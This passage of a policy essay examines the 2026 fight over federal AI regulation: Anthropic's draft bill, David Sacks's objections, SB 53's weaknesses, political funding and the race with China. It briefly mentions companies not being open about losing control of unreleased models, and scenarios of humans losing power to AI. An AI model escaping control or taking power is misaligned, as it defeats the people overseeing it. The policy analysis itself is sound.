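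Amodei replies that Anthropic has only supported rules that apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) includes the objection that 10^25 operations is only 1% of what today's frontier models use, so the rules would cover far more than the frontier. The 1% figure assumes about 10^27 operations per model, but Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. The objection also leaves out the revenue and spending limits, which would exempt most of the small developers Sacks worries about.

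The waiting period would be an odd choice for a market leader. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only the first company to reach a new level of capability had to wait, 90 days could erase its lead. If every company had to wait in turn, the leader would probably keep it. The essay's outline allows either version, and the choice between them would be one of the best tests of whether the law favored Anthropic.

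Sacks had made a different argument in September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission if they think their unreleased models are too dangerous. Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure "universal compliance".

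It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will fight for these proposals. Between the October draft and the November essay, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which made stricter legislation more likely regardless of what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's next draft bill will be better evidence than the essay. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the Senate agreement between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. That report supports neither side unless the senators or Anthropic explain whether the company wanted a stronger or a weaker bill.

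### Do companies weaken the rules?

Many safety advocates make the opposite complaint to Sacks's, that the laws AI companies get are too lenient. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. Its members argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and could not be trusted to write the rules.

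ARI, which signed that letter, has also argued against using SB 53 as a national standard. Under SB 53, a developer can state in its published framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It can also drop a promise by publishing a new version of the framework. If it finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law doesn't require it to reduce that risk. California can amend its law in the next session, but Congress may take years, so a weak federal law would probably last longer.

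The legislative record supports these critics better than it supports Sacks. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. The later state bills CSIS compared did not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois kept mandatory audits. This does not prove that lobbying caused each change, since Newsom and Hochul had their own objections.

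Both complaints can be true of the same law. A company might want a federal statute strict enough to reassure customers but mild enough to cost it little, and Anthropic's October draft would roughly have met both conditions. That would be a reason to strengthen the draft. Sacks treats the companies' self-interest as a reason to reject their proposals, but a rule that benefits Anthropic could still prevent a cyberattack.

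### Money on both sides

Philanthropists paid for much of the early policy work on catastrophic risk. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding a program that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in a company whose cause he supported as a philanthropist.

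| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET, the Georgetown research center | $55 million | 2019 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, for work on AI and biosecurity | More than $15 million | 2023 |
| Investors and technology executives | Leading the Future, a group of political committees | $125 million raised | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards | $20 million | February 2026 |
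| Meta | Its own political committees | $65 million, of which it withdrew $25 million | 2026 midterms |

Townhall says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, but it gives no source and doesn't separate lobbying from scientific research. A grant is a good reason to check a think tank's work, but it doesn't reliably predict the think tank's conclusions. RAND took Open Philanthropy's money in 2023, but its 2024 risk assessment for Homeland Security described scenarios of humans losing power to AI as thought exercises.

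The industry's election money is easier to interpret because its purpose is to choose legislators. Leading the Future favors a single national framework over strict state laws, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. A year later, Brockman and Sam Altman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Brockman donated in a personal capacity, but both the donation and the essay are evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want.

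Anthropic's money also makes it harder to see these groups as a single network with one aim. Brad Carson, ARI's president, helped found Public First, which Anthropic funded, but ARI still signed a letter saying that AI companies can't be trusted to set the rules.

The amounts in the table aren't directly comparable, because multi-year research grants and election advertising serve different purposes. But opponents of strict regulation clearly had more to spend on the midterms. Leading the Future raised over six times what Anthropic gave in February, not counting Meta's money. Mowshowitz quotes a report describing Meta's withdrawal as "unusual" and a cut of roughly 40%. Meta may have decided that its spending was achieving little.

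### Would regulation help China?

Sacks's other main argument is that the United States would lose its lead in AI under strict rules. In June 2025, FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China* quoted him as saying that regulation driven by fear would have kept America from dominating the internet. He said he would consider the AI race won if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's computing power in five years. By August 2026 he was warning that pre-release testing would become a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in line as drivers do for a license, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

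The worry that developers would have to wait for approval is reasonable. The Food and Drug Administration normally aims to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and a wait that long would be ruinous for a model that competitors could match in three months. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem because it has no general approval stage before release. It could still cause delays if only a few organizations qualified as verifiers, although only the very largest developers would need one.

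The larger the United States' lead, the more delay it could accept without losing it. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a waiting period added 30 days to each new generation of models, and developers produced three generations a year, they would lose 90 days a year. A six-month lead would then disappear in two years if Chinese progress did not slow. The loss would be smaller if developers used the wait for safety work and improvements that didn't depend on the new model.

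Supporters of regulation reply that the United States can also slow China down. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and other advanced technology. Mowshowitz doubts that Chinese developers, once they caught up, would push the frontier much further on their own. Both replies are forecasts, as is Sacks's prediction that China would win. There is better evidence that Chinese developers are close behind. Hot Air reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, and that some Chinese open models cost as little as a thirtieth as much as American ones.

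How much a law would harm open models depends on what it requires. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, which Meta could do about as easily for an open model as for a closed one, so the law hardly affects whether Meta releases a model's weights. A duty to shut down every copy of a model would effectively ban releasing weights, since developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The Paris Call avoids this by limiting its shutdown commitment to models within a company's control. If Congress imposed a shutdown duty without that limit, American companies would probably stop releasing open models, and customers who wanted one would turn to Chinese developers, whom Congress can't regulate directly.

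American experience with these laws is not enough to tell how much regulation slows development. SB 53 has mainly required documents, and American companies have kept releasing new models while it has been in force. The clearest delays of 2026 came instead from the government's improvised restriction of Fable, which lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's own decision to postpone training by at least six weeks.
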